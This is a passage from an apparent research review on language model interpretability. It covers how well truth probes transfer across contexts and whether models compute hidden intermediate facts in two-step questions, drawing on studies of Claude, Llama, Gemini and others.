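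A single probe trained on every domain did well on all of them, which is compatible with these failures. Suppose activations have two dimensions, and in one context true statements lie at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0), while in another they lie at (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe that uses only the first coordinate separates true from false perfectly in the first context but gives every statement in the second a score of 0. A probe that adds the coordinates works perfectly in both, but finding it requires labels from both contexts.

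*The Truth Was Never Gone* cites work from 2026 that similarly describes context as rotating and rescaling the direction of truth without destroying it. It also cites a finding that changing only the writing style reduced the accuracy of probes on a 27-billion-parameter model to chance. Truth may therefore be decodable in each context, but along a direction that is only partly shared between contexts.

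Post-training, the stage that turns a model of text into a chat assistant, can make the problem worse. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes transferred much better between ordinary statements and sycophantic lies in models without post-training. Scale may increase some kinds of sharing. Anthropic reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does, though a feature for a concept does not record whether a claim about that concept is true.

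### Through the middle fact or around it

Two-step questions test more directly whether an answer depends on a hidden fact. A model could complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" by working out that the state is Texas and then recalling its capital, or by using a learned direct link from Dallas to Austin. The state's name appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so the state is latent in the ordinary sense, although the model recalls it instead of inferring it from uncertain evidence.

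*Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes a test of this prompt on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic researchers replaced the activations that represented Texas with those for California, and the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. For this prompt, then, the intermediate fact (Texas) can be decoded from the activations, and the model uses it to answer. The swap also suggests that the model uses some of the same later steps for different states, since those steps could use California, which the prompt had not mentioned.

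Other prompts give less consistent results. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" to test whether the description made the model recall Stevie Wonder internally, and whether stronger recall led it to make better use of what it knew about his mother. The evidence was strong for the first step but only moderate for the second, and larger models were better only at the first. A probe could therefore detect Stevie Wonder in a model even if the model's answer barely depended on him.

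*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) found both routes in one model, a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The study used the logit lens to follow each step through the layers on questions the model answered correctly. When the task was to translate a word's opposite into Spanish, the English opposite usually appeared first, so "bogus" would lead to "authentic" and then "auténtico". When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name did not appear at all. In 82% of the examples, the signal for the middle fact was either clearly present or almost absent.

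The logit lens detects only what resembles an output word, so it could miss a director encoded in some other form. But a second way of reading the activations gave similar results, and interventions supported the distinction between using the middle fact and skipping it. The model tended to skip the middle fact when a simple geometric shift moved the question's representation close to the answer's. Accuracy was only weakly related to whether the model skipped it. This is some of the clearest evidence that a language model can predict correctly without using a fact that a person would consider essential.

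A model that has both facts may still be unable to combine them. Khandelwal and Pavlick counted the questions on which a model could answer each step separately but not the two together. The share fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, which can reason in writing before it answers.

#### Ruling out the shortcut

Correct answers are better evidence of a two-step process if the model could not have learned a direct link. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, exclude questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tunes models on invented facts, which no earlier text could have linked. The models answered single-step questions accurately. They also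 answered two-step questions accurately when they could write out their reasoning, but did no better than chance when they could not.

Later models do much better with facts from pretraining. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tests models on questions that combine facts unlikely to occur together. One question is who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. A model must get from rubidium to 37, and from 1937 to Roger Martin du Gard, without writing out the steps. Always giving the most common answer would score less than 5%. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-step questions correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions.

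Gemini 3 Pro reached these scores only when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question, and it scored 46% and 18% without them. The numbers contain no part of the answer, so the improvement probably comes from the extra computation that a longer prompt allows. Researchers can't switch off this model's written reasoning, so the test marked a response wrong if it included any. There is still a small chance that some reasoning went unreported. The scores are good evidence that the models use middle facts, because a shortcut is unlikely, but they don't show where the facts are in the activations or whether a probe could read them.

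A network can evidently predict a great deal of text well before it learns to compute a simple hidden step. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models from scratch and asked them for one person's birth year, both directly and through a question that required a second person as the middle step. Every model scored at least 99.1% on the direct question when no other text came before it. On the two-step question, most scored close to chance, and only those with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%. Most of that advantage over chance disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first.

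#### Facts to say and facts to use

Models can more easily find the middle fact when the prompt demonstrates the task. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) prompted Gemma 2 with examples that paired a place with the capital of its country but never named the country. The model appeared to work out the country first, using a small set of attention heads. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar order in a model trained on two-step questions, where the middle fact was strongly present by the fifth layer, before the second step began.

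The failures with invented facts seem to have a more specific cause than a missing middle fact. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) points out that a network can learn the two single steps using unrelated features. It might represent Stevie Wonder one way as the answer to "Who sang 'Superstition'?" and another way as the subject of "Who is Stevie Wonder's mother?" It would then answer both questions correctly but couldn't use the first answer to find the second. Adding training examples that map each middle item to itself connected the two representations, and small models could then answer two-step questions they had not trained on. The paper acknowledges that its simplest network still solved the task with a kind of shortcut.

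*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) similarly finds that fine-tuning a language model stores a new fact as an answer to give, but when the model combines two facts, the second step needs the fact in the form in which the model reads an entity. When researchers stored the fact in that second form, models combined it with other facts more often than they combined facts of their own. The same fact can therefore be decodable in two places without being shared between them. A reporter trained on what a model is about to say could miss the form the model reasons with, and testing the reporter only on questions the model answers directly would give people no reason to notice.
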